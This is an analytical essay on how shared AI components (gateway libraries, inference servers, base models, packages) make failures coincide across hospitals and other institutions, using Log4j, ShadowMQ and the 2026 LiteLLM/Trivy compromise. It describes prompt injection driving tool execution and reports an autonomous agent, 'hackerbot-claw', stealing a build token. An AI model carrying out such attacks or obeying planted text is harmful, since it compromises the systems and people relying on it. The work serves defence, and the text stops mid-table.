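# Correlated failure from reusing AI components across many institutions

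## What institutions reuse, and why shared parts make failures coincide

Correlated failure is the tendency of several institutions to fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. In artificial intelligence it comes largely from reuse. Most hospitals, banks and employers assemble their AI systems from models, instructions, documents and software that other people made, and they use many of the same parts. A fault in a shared part can then appear in many places at once. Some of these faults are hidden misbehaviour, meaning a fault or a planted behaviour that the part's ordinary tests do not reveal, and they can spread widely before anyone looks for them.

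Researchers call this sharing monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field if all the fields hold the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the term to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends it to systems that are similar because they were built with common components, such as the same training data. The wider sense fits current practice better, since two institutions can share several parts without running identical systems.

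### The parts of one assistant

A nurse might ask a hospital's AI assistant how much of a blood thinner to give a patient with failing kidneys.

The question goes first to a gateway library, software that gives programmers one way to reach many companies' models and holds the passwords for each. The hospital's programmers downloaded it from a public repository, as did programmers at banks, universities and software firms. The assistant then adds a system prompt, the standing text that sets out the model's role and limits. A consulting firm wrote this one and gives nearly the same text to all its health care clients. Because the question concerns a dose, the assistant also loads an agent skill, a package of instructions, often with scripts, for one task. A pharmacist at another hospital published the skill, and forty hospitals now have it.

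The next component is the retrieval pipeline, which finds relevant passages and puts them into the model's prompt. It consists of documents, an index, an embedding model and code. An embedding model turns passages into lists of numbers that are close together when the passages have similar meanings. The documents are drug guides from a publisher that supplies most hospitals in the country. The embedding model and the code are free downloads that are also popular with insurers and law firms.

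All this text finally reaches the base model, a general language model with users in every industry. A cloud company runs the model for the hospital. An adapter, a small file of extra weights, changes the base model's behaviour without replacing it. A medical software company trained the adapter on clinical notes and sells it to other hospitals.

Each of these parts is a component, and so is a vendor's service that scores job applicants for the hospital's personnel office. The components have different users, so an error in the drug guides would affect hospitals and hardly anyone else, while a flaw in the gateway library would also affect banks. The hospital therefore belongs to half a dozen overlapping groups of institutions that could fail together, and it cannot find out who else is in them by inspecting its own system.

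### Reuse by reference and reuse by copy

Reuse by reference means using a component that its supplier runs, or that the user's systems keep fetching from the supplier, so that the supplier's changes reach every user. The hosted base model is reused this way. Reuse by copy means taking a copy and keeping it. The dosing skill sits on the hospital's own server as it was when someone downloaded it, so the hospital avoids any errors the skill's author introduces later but also misses any corrections. Some components can be reused either way. A library is reused by reference if the hospital's systems download the newest version every night, but pinning it to one exact version makes it behave much more like a copy.

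Hospitals have already experienced a large failure caused by a shared component that its supplier updates centrally, although the component was security software and not AI. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update of its Falcon program to millions of Windows computers, and those that installed it crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems for signs of ransomware. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), they report disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data, or 34%. They counted 128 outages that day on the connections hospitals use to exchange health records, compared with a mean of 6 a day over the previous two weeks. External scans cannot establish how patient care was affected, but the researchers classed 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services as patient-facing,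 including imaging and fetal monitoring.

Reuse by reference usually delivers repairs as fast as it delivers faults, but in this case someone had to repair each crashed computer by hand. Of the affected hospitals whose outages the researchers timed, about 8% had outages of more than 48 hours.

### Three ways for failures to coincide

One running service can fail for everybody who depends on it. If the cloud company's servers go down, or the company switches to a new version of the base model that misreads decimal points, every client has the problem in the same hour. The problem has one cause and can usually be fixed in one place.

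Separate copies can also carry the same fault. Suppose the dosing skill miscalculates for patients who weigh less than 40 kilograms. The forty hospitals that hold copies are unconnected, but each will get the dose wrong when such a patient arrives. These failures occur in the same type of case but at different times, so each hospital may mistake its own incident for a local accident. Each copy also has to be repaired separately.

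Parts that different companies built separately can make the same mistake because they learned from similar material. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists likely sources of similarity between models: overlapping training data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, similar internal designs, and similar training methods. A hospital that buys a second model from a second company no longer depends on a single service, but both models may have the same blind spot. In experiments with language-model agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company.

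Bommasani and colleagues used census and credit records to test whether shared training data is enough to make failures coincide. They trained small groups of models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether a borrower was a good risk and whether the loan exceeded a set amount. In some groups all the models learned from the same sample of records, while in others each model had its own sample of the same size from the same source. With some exceptions, models that shared a sample failed the same individuals more often. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because error rates were nearly identical in the two kinds of group.

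Their results for shared base models were less clear-cut. On photographs of faces, the failures of models built from a common base model coincided *less* than those of models the researchers trained from scratch on the test collection alone. The researchers guess that the base model's much broader training kept the models built from it from picking up the quirks of that collection. The number of parts two systems share is therefore only a rough guide to how often they will fail together.

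### The same average, with wider swings

Suppose N institutions each fail with probability p in a given month. The expected number of failures is Np, however similar the institutions are, because expected values add even when the failures are correlated.

The variance, which measures how far the number of failures tends to stray from its average, does depend on the connection. Each institution contributes p(1 − p) to it. Each pair of institutions, counted once in either order, contributes a further p(1 − p)r, where r is the correlation between their failures: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together. There are N(N − 1) such ordered pairs, which gives

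variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)p(1 − p)r = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The formula is standard for counting linked failures. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori derive it in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* for a family of models that can be applied to loan defaults and storage system failures.

If 100 hospitals each fail with probability 0.01, the expected number of failures is 1. The variance is 0.99 when the correlation r is 0, and 0.99 × 10.9, or about 10.8, when r is 0.1. With r = 0.1, once one hospital has failed, the chance that any particular other hospital has also failed rises from 1% to 10.9%.

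The mean and the correlation do not determine the whole distribution, so calculating the probability of a particular outcome requires choosing a model. A common choice is the beta-binomial, in which all the hospitals share an underlying failure rate that varies randomly from month to month. The middle row below comes from this model.

| Correlation r | Expected failures | Variance | Chance of a month with no failures | Chance of a month with ten or more |
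|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 37% | about 1 in 13 million |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.8 | 79% | about 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 1% (all 100 fail) |

Correlated failures make a typical month look better. Someone who watched the hospitals in the middle row for a year would have roughly a 70% chance of never seeing ten fail together, and would probably judge them safer than the independent hospitals in the top row, where at least one fails in most months.

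### Measuring joint failure

To judge whether systems fail together too often, we need to know how often they would do so by chance. The independence baseline is the rate of joint failure we would expect if each system kept its own failure rate but failed independently. The baseline for every system failing at once is the product of their separate failure rates. Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of joint failure by this product. A ratio of 1 matches independence, and a higher ratio means that the systems tend to fail on the same cases. In hiring, where a failure is a rejection, the extreme case is systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to rejects them.

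*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines an audit of commercial AI services, including speech recognisers from Microsoft, IBM and Google. On about 2,000 recordings in the DIGIT dataset, the three recognisers had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472). In fact all three failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Services failed together more often than independence would predict on all eleven datasets in the audit, which also covered facial expressions and the sentiment of written reviews.

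Such a ratio is hard to interpret without the individual failure rates, because it grows when failures are rare. On another speech dataset, the services erred on only 1.9%, 2.5% and 8.1% of recordings and all failed on about 1%, which puts the ratio above 100. But on both datasets, the cases that all three services got wrong made up somewhat more than half of those the best service got wrong. The overlap was about the same, and the ratio was higher because the rate of joint failure expected by chance was so low.

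The other complication is that some cases may be harder than others for any system. Toups and colleagues deliberately made no allowance for this in the baseline, arguing that what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person. They had no trouble labelling the faces in their examples that all three services got wrong. That is a fair reason to keep the measure simple, but it means a ratio of five shows only that failures cluster. An investigator still has to find out whether a common component is responsible.

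Two good models agree mostly because both are right, so agreement between systems doesn't measure how often they fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of how far training can reduce correlated failure, therefore targets the joint error of individually accurate models.

### When the shared part is the better choice

Suppose each of the 100 hospitals writes its own dosing component, and each component independently has a 2% chance of failing in a given month. The expected number of failures per month is two. If the hospitals all adopt one shared component with a 1% chance of failing, the expected number drops to one, but no month has exactly one failure. On average, nothing goes wrong in 99 months out of 100, and in the remaining month all 100 hospitals fail together. With separate components, the chance of all 100 failing in the same month is too small to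 matter.

The shared component may well be the better one. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argues that security has economies of scale, so one operating system that experts have locked down is safer than two maintained by less expert staff. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that bias may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend directly on a single algorithm than when they result from many algorithms interacting. A good audit of a shared component also benefits every user, if the repair can reach them.

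A hospital that looks only at its own risk has an easy decision, because a 1% risk is lower than a 2% risk. The comparison leaves out whether 99 other hospitals fail in the same month. Every hospital reasons the same way, so a monoculture forms without anyone choosing it. Banks face a version of this problem with their investments. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes a tension between the assets that individual banks want to hold and the spread of assets across banks that best avoids multiple failures.

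Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a stronger result that doesn't require a disaster. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates afresh, which helps when every ranking contains errors. Under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The result depends on the algorithm's advantage being modest, since a nearly perfect ranking would serve both firms well.

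For society, the better choice depends on how much harm a joint failure does. If a single hospital's failure does 1 unit of harm, the home-made components do about 2 units a month on average, since they seldom fail in large numbers and the separate harms add up. The shared component's average monthly harm is 1% of the harm done when all 100 hospitals fail together. If that joint failure does 100 units of harm, the sum of 100 separate failures, the shared component averages 1 unit a month and is the right choice for everyone. It remains the better choice until a joint failure does more than 200 units of harm, twice the sum. A shared component that failed only 0.1% of the time would remain better until a joint failure did twenty times the sum.

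For many uses, the total harm from a shared failure is about the sum of the harms at each institution. If an assistant garbles appointment letters at a hundred hospitals, the harm is about a hundred times that at one, or slightly less because a single investigation can serve them all. Emergency care is different because hospitals depend on each other. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments that were not attacked but whose neighbour was under a month-long attack. They saw more patients, more ambulances, longer waits and more people leaving before being seen. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites a study by Pham and colleagues of cardiac arrests outside hospital. At facilities near an attacked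 hospital, survival with a good neurological outcome fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. Those facilities were still working. If all the hospitals in a region lost the same system in the same hour, ambulances would have nowhere better to go, and the total harm could plausibly be well over twice the sum.

Conclusions about sharing in one field may not hold in another. Hedden and Raghavan judge the usual objections to monoculture weaker than critics suppose, but part of their argument depends on the number of jobs being roughly fixed, so that a common ranking used in hiring changes who is left without work but hardly changes how many people are. They leave medicine to future research, and there is no similar limit on how many hospitals can give the same wrong dose.

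A hundred hospitals can also share a few components, rather than all using the same one or each building its own. If fifty use one component and fifty use another, and each component fails 1% of the time, the expected number of hospital failures is still one. The chance that all 100 hospitals fail together drops from 1% to 0.01%, while the chance that exactly half of them fail is about 2%. Schneier is sceptical of this kind of diversity, remarking that two varieties of potato are little better than one when hundreds are available. For accidental faults, a second component helps more than that remark suggests, provided that the two components fail independently.

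## How flaws spread through shared software: Log4j and ShadowMQ

Ordinary software provides the best-measured examples of one faulty component reaching many institutions. Programmers publish reusable code as packages, and public repositories record which packages depend on which others, so researchers can measure how far a flaw spreads. The Log4j flaw of 2021 spread through these recorded dependencies. ShadowMQ, a flaw in programs that run AI models, spread at least partly because programmers copied files from one project into another, which leaves no such record.

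### Log4j and the packages that depended on it

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to log their activity. Many versions treated certain patterns in the logged text as instructions to look something up on another computer. An attacker who got such a pattern into a log could make the server run code they chose.

The Log4j flaw became public on December 9, 2021. A week later, Google (2021) surveyed Maven Central, the main public repository of Java packages, and counted a package as affected if at least one of its versions depended on the flawed code. It found 35,863 affected packages, more than 8% of the repository. The average published flaw in a Maven package affects 2% of the repository, and the median less than 0.1%.

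Only about 7,000 of these packages used Log4j directly. The other 80% got it through packages they depended on. In most cases Log4j was five levels down the chain of dependencies, and in some it was nine. A programmer could easily have shipped Log4j without choosing it or even knowing of it.

The first estimate was too high by a factor of two, even though this was the most closely watched software flaw of its time. The original notice had listed two parts of Log4j, but a later clarification named only one of them, log4j-core, as flawed. By December 19, Google put the total at just over 17,000 packages, or about 4% of the repository.

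A flaw like this can make unconnected institutions fail at the same time, unlike the faulty dosing skill described earlier. Once the flaw is public, attackers can try it in the same week on every server they can reach.

### How fast the repairs travelled

Less than a week after the Log4j flaw was disclosed, 4,620 of the 35,863 affected packages, about 13%, had a repaired version. Google described this as a massive effort, and it was quick by past standards. Only 48% of the Maven Central packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever been repaired.

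Long dependency chains were one reason for the delay. Java programmers usually specify an exact version of each package they use. When Log4j's maintainers release a repaired version, packages that use Log4j directly stay on the old one until their own maintainers update the version number. Maintainers of the packages that depend on those must then do the same. Suppose five maintainers must act in turn, and each has an 80% chance of doing so within a month of being able to. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

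Under Java's rules, a version requested near the top of the chain takes precedence over one requested further down, so a hospital's programmers could request the repaired Log4j themselves and override the packages in between. They would first have to discover that Log4j was in their system.

Programmers who use npm, the main repository for JavaScript, more often accept a range of versions. A program might take any release of a package from 18.1.1 up to, but not including, 19.0.0. By convention, only a release that changes the first number should break other people's code. This is close to reuse by reference, since the next build picks up a repair automatically. Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM*, tested how well it works by reconstructing what npm would have installed at different times in the past. When developers followed the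 numbering rules, security repairs reached dependent packages quickly in about 90% of cases. Developers did not always follow the rules, however. One package that requires an old version can also keep updates from reaching every package that depends on it. Most packages still had some out-of-date dependencies.

Developers who accept new versions automatically also accept any malicious ones, so some prefer to pin their dependencies to specific versions. Pinning still gives developers of npm packages limited control. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) points out that they can pin only the packages they use directly, not those further down the dependency chain.

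Old versions of Log4j have stayed in circulation for years. In early 2022, close to 50% of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. The share had fallen to 13% by 2025, but that was still more than 42 million downloads that year, according to the *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) from Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software components. Among the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025).

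These figures count downloads rather than installations, so they overstate the number of vulnerable programs by an unknown amount. Automated systems often download the same file again each time they rebuild a program, and some organisations repeat more than 5,000 downloads in a single week. But the figures show that many build systems were still downloading versions known for four years to be dangerous. Sonatype attributes this mostly to habit: someone pins a version once, colleagues copy the settings into the next project, and nobody is responsible for revisiting them.

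The Log4j flaw was fairly easy for users to fix, since they could move to a safe version without rewriting their own programs. A flaw in another Java library, commons-lang, is harder to fix. The library's maintainers repaired it in July 2025, but only in the third generation, and programs written for the second generation need extensive changes to use the third. In the months that followed, 99.88% of downloads were of the vulnerable version.

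### Seventy-nine packages and thirty-nine maintainers

Log4j's reach was unusual, but many other packages could cause failures on a similar scale. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies among all 676,539 packages on npm as of April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. The average package used only 2.8 others directly, and the rest were brought in by those packages' own dependencies. All of them ran with the full privileges of the program that included them.

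The five npm packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 other packages depending on them, roughly 20% to 25% of npm. Twenty maintainers together could affect more than half of npm. Two companies that had chosen entirely different packages might still have depended on the same few people. Disruption can also spread without a fault. In March 2016 the author of a small utility called left-pad removed it from npm, and a large share of all packages became unavailable because they depended on it directly or indirectly.

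Zimmermann and colleagues also found that, for most of the period they studied, between 30% and 40% of packages relied on code with a publicly known, unrepaired flaw. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of about 1.08 million npm packages and found that 21.6% had a known flaw somewhere in their dependencies. This lower figure does not establish that npm has become safer, because the two studies used different methods. Zimmermann and colleagues counted every package downstream of one with an unrepaired flaw, while Robinson and colleagues checked the particular versions that each package's current release would install.

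The newer study's more important result for correlated failure is that a few flaws account for much of the exposure. Robinson and colleagues found 1,515 different flaws in these dependencies, but just 7 of them made up 25% of the cases in which a package had inherited a flaw, and 23 made up half. If each flaw had affected its own small group of packages, the total exposure could have been the same, but no single discovery would have put a large part of npm at risk.

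The flaws also lasted a long time, with half still unrepaired 4 years and 11 months after the first vulnerable version appeared. Most of that time passed before the public knew about them. For 83% of the flaws, a repair was available before the official announcement, typically by about 19 days, and maintainers appear to have held back announcements until they had a repair to offer. This suggests that flaws often go unnoticed for most of the time they exist, or are noticed only by people who do not intend to report them. Years of trouble-free use are therefore weak evidence that a component has no hidden flaw.

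### Having the flawed code and using it

A program can contain a flawed package without ever running the flawed code. A program that uses only the date functions of a large library, for example, is at little risk from a bug in how the library handles compressed files.

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, measured how much this matters. They took about 3 million Java package releases from the year to September 2022. For each known flaw, they identified the functions that programmers had changed to fix it. They then mapped which functions in each package could call which others, and searched for a path from the package's own code to a flawed function.

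About a third of the releases had a flawed package somewhere among their dependencies, but fewer than 1% had a path to the flawed code itself. The search deliberately treated every function that outside code might call as a possible starting point, so it was more likely to find paths that no real program would follow than to miss simple ones.

The earlier estimates of exposure would therefore greatly overstate failure if read as estimates of it. The size of the overstatement depends on the flaw, and it was probably smaller for Log4j than for most, because programs that include a logging library usually use it to write logs. All these studies also count packages or downloads, and none measured how many hospitals or banks ran the flawed code.

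### ShadowMQ, a flaw in copied code

An inference server is the program that runs an AI model and answers users' requests. Large models often need several machines, so the parts of an inference server send messages to one another over a network. In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack handled these messages unsafely. It received them through the messaging library ZeroMQ and unpacked them with pickle, a standard Python format for storing objects. Unpacking pickled data can run code hidden in it. Llama Stack did not check who had sent a message, so anyone able to reach the connection could potentially take over the machine.

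Meta repaired its code in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly the same pattern in five other inference servers, made by different organisations. It named the pattern ShadowMQ and described all the cases together in November 2025. The Hacker News added some detail on the state of the repairs.

| Project | Evidence of copying | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | None reported; Oligo found the flaw here first | October 2024: replaced pickle with a format that holds only data |
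| vLLM | None reported | May 2025: made a newer engine the default, leaving the flaw in the old one |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Nearly identical pattern | May 2025: added a check on where messages come from |
| Modular Max Server | Logic borrowed from vLLM and SGLang | June 2025: replaced pickle with another format |
| SGLang | Flawed file labelled "Adapted from vLLM" | Incomplete repairs |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | Nearly identical pattern | No repair |

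Published evidence shows that SGLang copied code from vLLM, and that Modular Max Server copied code from both. It does not establish that copying spread the flaw to every affected project, as Oligo's summary claims, or that the flaw in Meta's code was the root cause, as The Hacker News reports. Oligo first saw the problem in Meta's project, but it may not have started there.

Some of the other teams may have made the same mistake independently. ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenient function that receives a message and unpacks it in one step, and Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about the danger of methods like this. Coding assistants also tend to repeat common examples, whether or not they are safe. In that case the shared component would be the teaching material, as with language models trained on the same web pages. Tracing copied files would not find mistakes that each team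 made independently, so the remedy would be different.

Where programmers did copy the file, the fix had no automatic way to reach the copy. A package that lists vLLM as a dependency can get the fix through an update, but a file pasted into SGLang is part of SGLang's own code and has no such link. The public notice in May 2025 identified the affected software by vLLM's name and versions, so a scanner searching for that name would miss the same code in another project. The comment at the top of SGLang's file could have alerted a person who read it, but ordinary update tools don't act on comments.

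vLLM's developers solved their problem by switching to a different engine by default and leaving the old file unchanged. This made matters worse for projects that had borrowed the code, such as SGLang, because they had no corrected version to copy. Each of the four projects that responded fully chose its own solution.

Most institutions that use these programs install them as packages, so they can get fixes in the normal way once the project releases them. As of November 2025, SGLang's users had no complete fix to install. The project listed xAI, LinkedIn, Oracle Cloud, Google Cloud and Stanford University among its adopters, but the list doesn't show how many had set up SGLang in a way that exposed the flaw. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but open connections don't necessarily unpack messages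 unsafely. Oligo demonstrated attacks on NVIDIA's and Modular's programs. It reported no case of criminals using the flaw, so ShadowMQ is good evidence of a weakness shared across the industry, but so far only a warning of a possible shared failure.

### Old weaknesses reached by a new route

Unsafe unpacking of data was a familiar problem long before language models existed. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) asked how much of what goes wrong in AI software is similarly familiar. They collected 295 security notices that mentioned language models or related tools, published between January 2025 and January 2026 by GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each notice gives the flaw's category from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

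The most common weaknesses in the notices were already familiar to security specialists. Twenty-four notices involved programs that let outsiders insert code, 22 involved programs that let them insert commands, and another 22 involved the unsafe unpacking found in ShadowMQ. The researchers found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models, so existing tools for finding and repairing such weaknesses should also work on AI software.

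This result is less surprising given the source of the data. Security notices cover flaws in particular packages, and the catalogue covers flaws in code. If a hospital's model often recommends the wrong dose, nobody will normally issue a security notice about it.

Shifat and colleagues partly got around this by reading a random sample of 100 notices and labelling them with a second list, which the security organisation OWASP wrote for applications built on language models. A notice could have several labels. Supply chain risks, meaning compromised or flawed models, data, tools and dependencies, appeared in 44. Excessive agency, in which a model has more power to act than it should, appeared in 20, and prompt injection, in which text fed to a model manipulates its behaviour, appeared in 18. None received the misinformation label.

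Ten notices described flaws that combined prompt injection with excessive agency. In one, an attacker's text influences the model, the model puts that text into the settings for a tool, and the software passes the settings on to be executed. The last step is a familiar kind of coding error, and the notice records it as one. The model's role in getting the text there is new, and the standard notice has no field for it. An institution therefore cannot search the database for flaws that an attacker could reach through its model, and the researchers had to find them by reading the notices.

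Repairing the tool closes this route, but the model will still tend to follow planted text, and the same model may be connected to many other tools at other institutions.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Every count in this section depends on recognising the same flaw in different places. This is possible for a software flaw because it has an official number, a list of affected versions and, once repaired, a set of changed lines. Mir and colleagues could search 3 million releases because they knew from the repairs which functions to look for. A hospital with a full list of its software components, known as a bill of materials, can check whether it has the flawed Log4j, replace it, and confirm that the flawed version is gone.

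Suppose instead that the hospital's base model sometimes reads "0.5 mg" as "5 mg" when the patient's notes are very long. The cause lies somewhere in billions of weights, most of which also contribute to things the model does well, so there is often no faulty line of code to remove. The developer can train the model further on examples of the mistake. Tests may then show that the mistake has become rarer, but they cannot show that it is gone from every kind of note. The extra training may also change the model's answers to unrelated questions. Another company's adapted version of the model will have different weights, so comparing the two files will not reveal whether it makes the same mistake.

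Some faults in AI systems are in a specific place. Sonatype found files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that gave an outsider control of any machine that loaded them. Many of the suspicious models there appeared to be demonstrations by security researchers, and several had few downloads. The danger in such a file comes from ordinary code packed alongside the weights, and a scanner can look for that code. A person can also find and correct a wrong dose in a drug guide or a careless sentence in a system prompt. The lessons of Log4j and ShadowMQ apply most directly to these parts around the model, and least to behaviour learned in training.

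Matching software flaws is also less exact in practice than in principle. When Sonatype checked the public records for 2025 against its own research, it found 20,362 packages wrongly marked as vulnerable and 167,286 vulnerable ones that the records had missed. Sonatype sells an alternative to those records, so it benefits from finding errors in them, but the halving of the Log4j count and SGLang's incomplete repairs also show that matching is difficult.

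Still, people can usually settle disputes about software by looking at the code. To produce anything like the Log4j count for a model's bad behaviour, investigators would have to run the same test cases through each institution's system and compare the errors, as Toups and colleagues did for three speech recognisers. This method would find only the failures that the test cases triggered.

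## An AI gateway compromised twice: LiteLLM in 2026

The Log4j and ShadowMQ flaws were programmers' mistakes, but in 2026 attackers twice planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a gateway library like the one in the hospital's assistant. Each time, the malicious versions were available for at most a few hours, but that was long enough for tens of thousands of downloads. Which institutions received them depended mostly on whether their systems automatically fetched the newest version.

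### One interface and many keys

LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 model services through a single interface, so programmers can switch between companies' models without rewriting their code. Developers use it either as a library inside their own software or as a proxy, a server that relays all of an organisation's model requests and tracks each team's spending.

Model companies identify their customers by secret keys, so the proxy needs a key for every service it uses, and it keeps them all in one database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, points out that anyone who breaks into the proxy server gets the keys to all the accounts behind it. A hospital that buys models from three companies to avoid depending on any one of them may still keep all three keys in one place.

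*Off Guard* (Cohen and Shriki, 2026) describes LiteLLM as the most popular open-source gateway for language models. A scan found roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers reachable from the public internet, and nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Many more copies run where the public internet can't reach them. PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, records 15 to 20 million installs of LiteLLM a week.

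### March: from a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the break-in to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's build system and took a powerful access token, a string of characters that works like a password. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, and some of the old access survived. On March 19 a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a related GitHub tool to malicious code.

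LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they built their software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain how this exposed the project. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so their build system picked up the malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing new releases, so Trivy could read those passwords even though it only needed to read code. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the security company Forcepoint, reports that the malware searched the build machine's memory and sent out the token for publishing on PyPI.

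On March 24, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both uploads bypassed the normal release process, and the project's public source code stayed clean. Reviewing that code before installing the package would therefore not have revealed the attack.

The malware collected cloud passwords, database passwords and other secrets from the machine it ran on. In version 1.82.7, it ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts. Since the standard installer, pip, is a Python program, installing the package was enough to start the malware.

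A bug in this second version made the malware start a new Python process, which ran the startup file again and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Engineers investigating the crashes traced them to LiteLLM. The security notice reproduced by Openwall (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with reporting the malware.

PyPI's *Incident Report* describes how such attacks spread from one package to others. Some people who install a malicious package also publish packages, and the attackers can use tokens stolen from them to put malware in those packages too. Institutions can thus fail together through a chain of different components, even if few of them use the one that was compromised first.

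### Three counts of the same attack

Published estimates of the March attack's downloads and duration differ widely. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, when PyPI blocked further installs. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, using PyPI's public download logs. LiteLLM puts the time at about 40 minutes.

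The download counts are easier to reconcile than the times. FutureSearch's figures work out to about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's to about 780, so the totals differ mostly because the periods differ in length. PyPI's 119,000 downloads could hardly have happened in 46 minutes, because that would have required about 2,600 a minute, and all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700.

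The accounts conflict on timing. LiteLLM and FutureSearch both put the upload at 10:39, and FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25. PyPI gives durations without clock times, but counting from 10:39 would put the first user's report at 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. None of the three explains the discrepancy. PyPI received the reports and carried out the quarantine, so its account probably deserves more weight. If PyPI is right, FutureSearch counted downloads for only the first 46 minutes, and roughly 72,000 more followed. Whichever account is right, an institution checking its old logs should use the longer period, and LiteLLM advised users to check everything up to 16:00.

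None of these figures counts infected machines, let alone institutions. FutureSearch treats each of the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 through pip as an infected environment, but automated systems often repeat downloads, as they did with Log4j. FutureSearch also counted about 14,500 downloads of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only in programs that loaded the proxy.

The much-quoted figure of 2,500 organisations comes from a list, published by the security company CloudSEK in August 2026, of organisations whose secrets the attackers might have obtained. CloudSEK reconstructed the list from roughly 434,000 files that it got from confidential sources and believed the attackers had captured. The Hacker News (2026) warns that the total is not a count of victims, and CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* likewise separates possible exposure from confirmed theft.

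Most of these organisations were probably exposed through the Trivy attack, not LiteLLM's. The malicious versions of LiteLLM did not exist before March 24, and SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 records it examined (95%) showed data collection before that date. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy. The other 103 organisations first appear on March 24, and leftover malware from the Trivy attack could account for some of them. An organisation that appears earlier could also have been hit again through LiteLLM, so the dates do not give an exact split. But SOCRadar's headline, which attributes more than 2,500 exposed companies to LiteLLM, does not fit its findings.

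The evidence of harm from Trivy is firmer. According to SOCRadar, the EU's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords, sampled 30,353 code repositories that used the Trivy tool on GitHub and found that 474, about 1.6%, had run the malicious code.

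### Who received the malicious versions

PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned. It divided the rate of malicious downloads, about 780 a minute, by the usual rate for all versions, 1,700 a minute. With FutureSearch's faster rate, the same calculation would give about 60%. Roughly half the downloads of a program that holds an organisation's keys were therefore of a version that nobody had yet had time to examine.

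FutureSearch looked at the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 2,054, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions.

| Version of LiteLLM the package asked for | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
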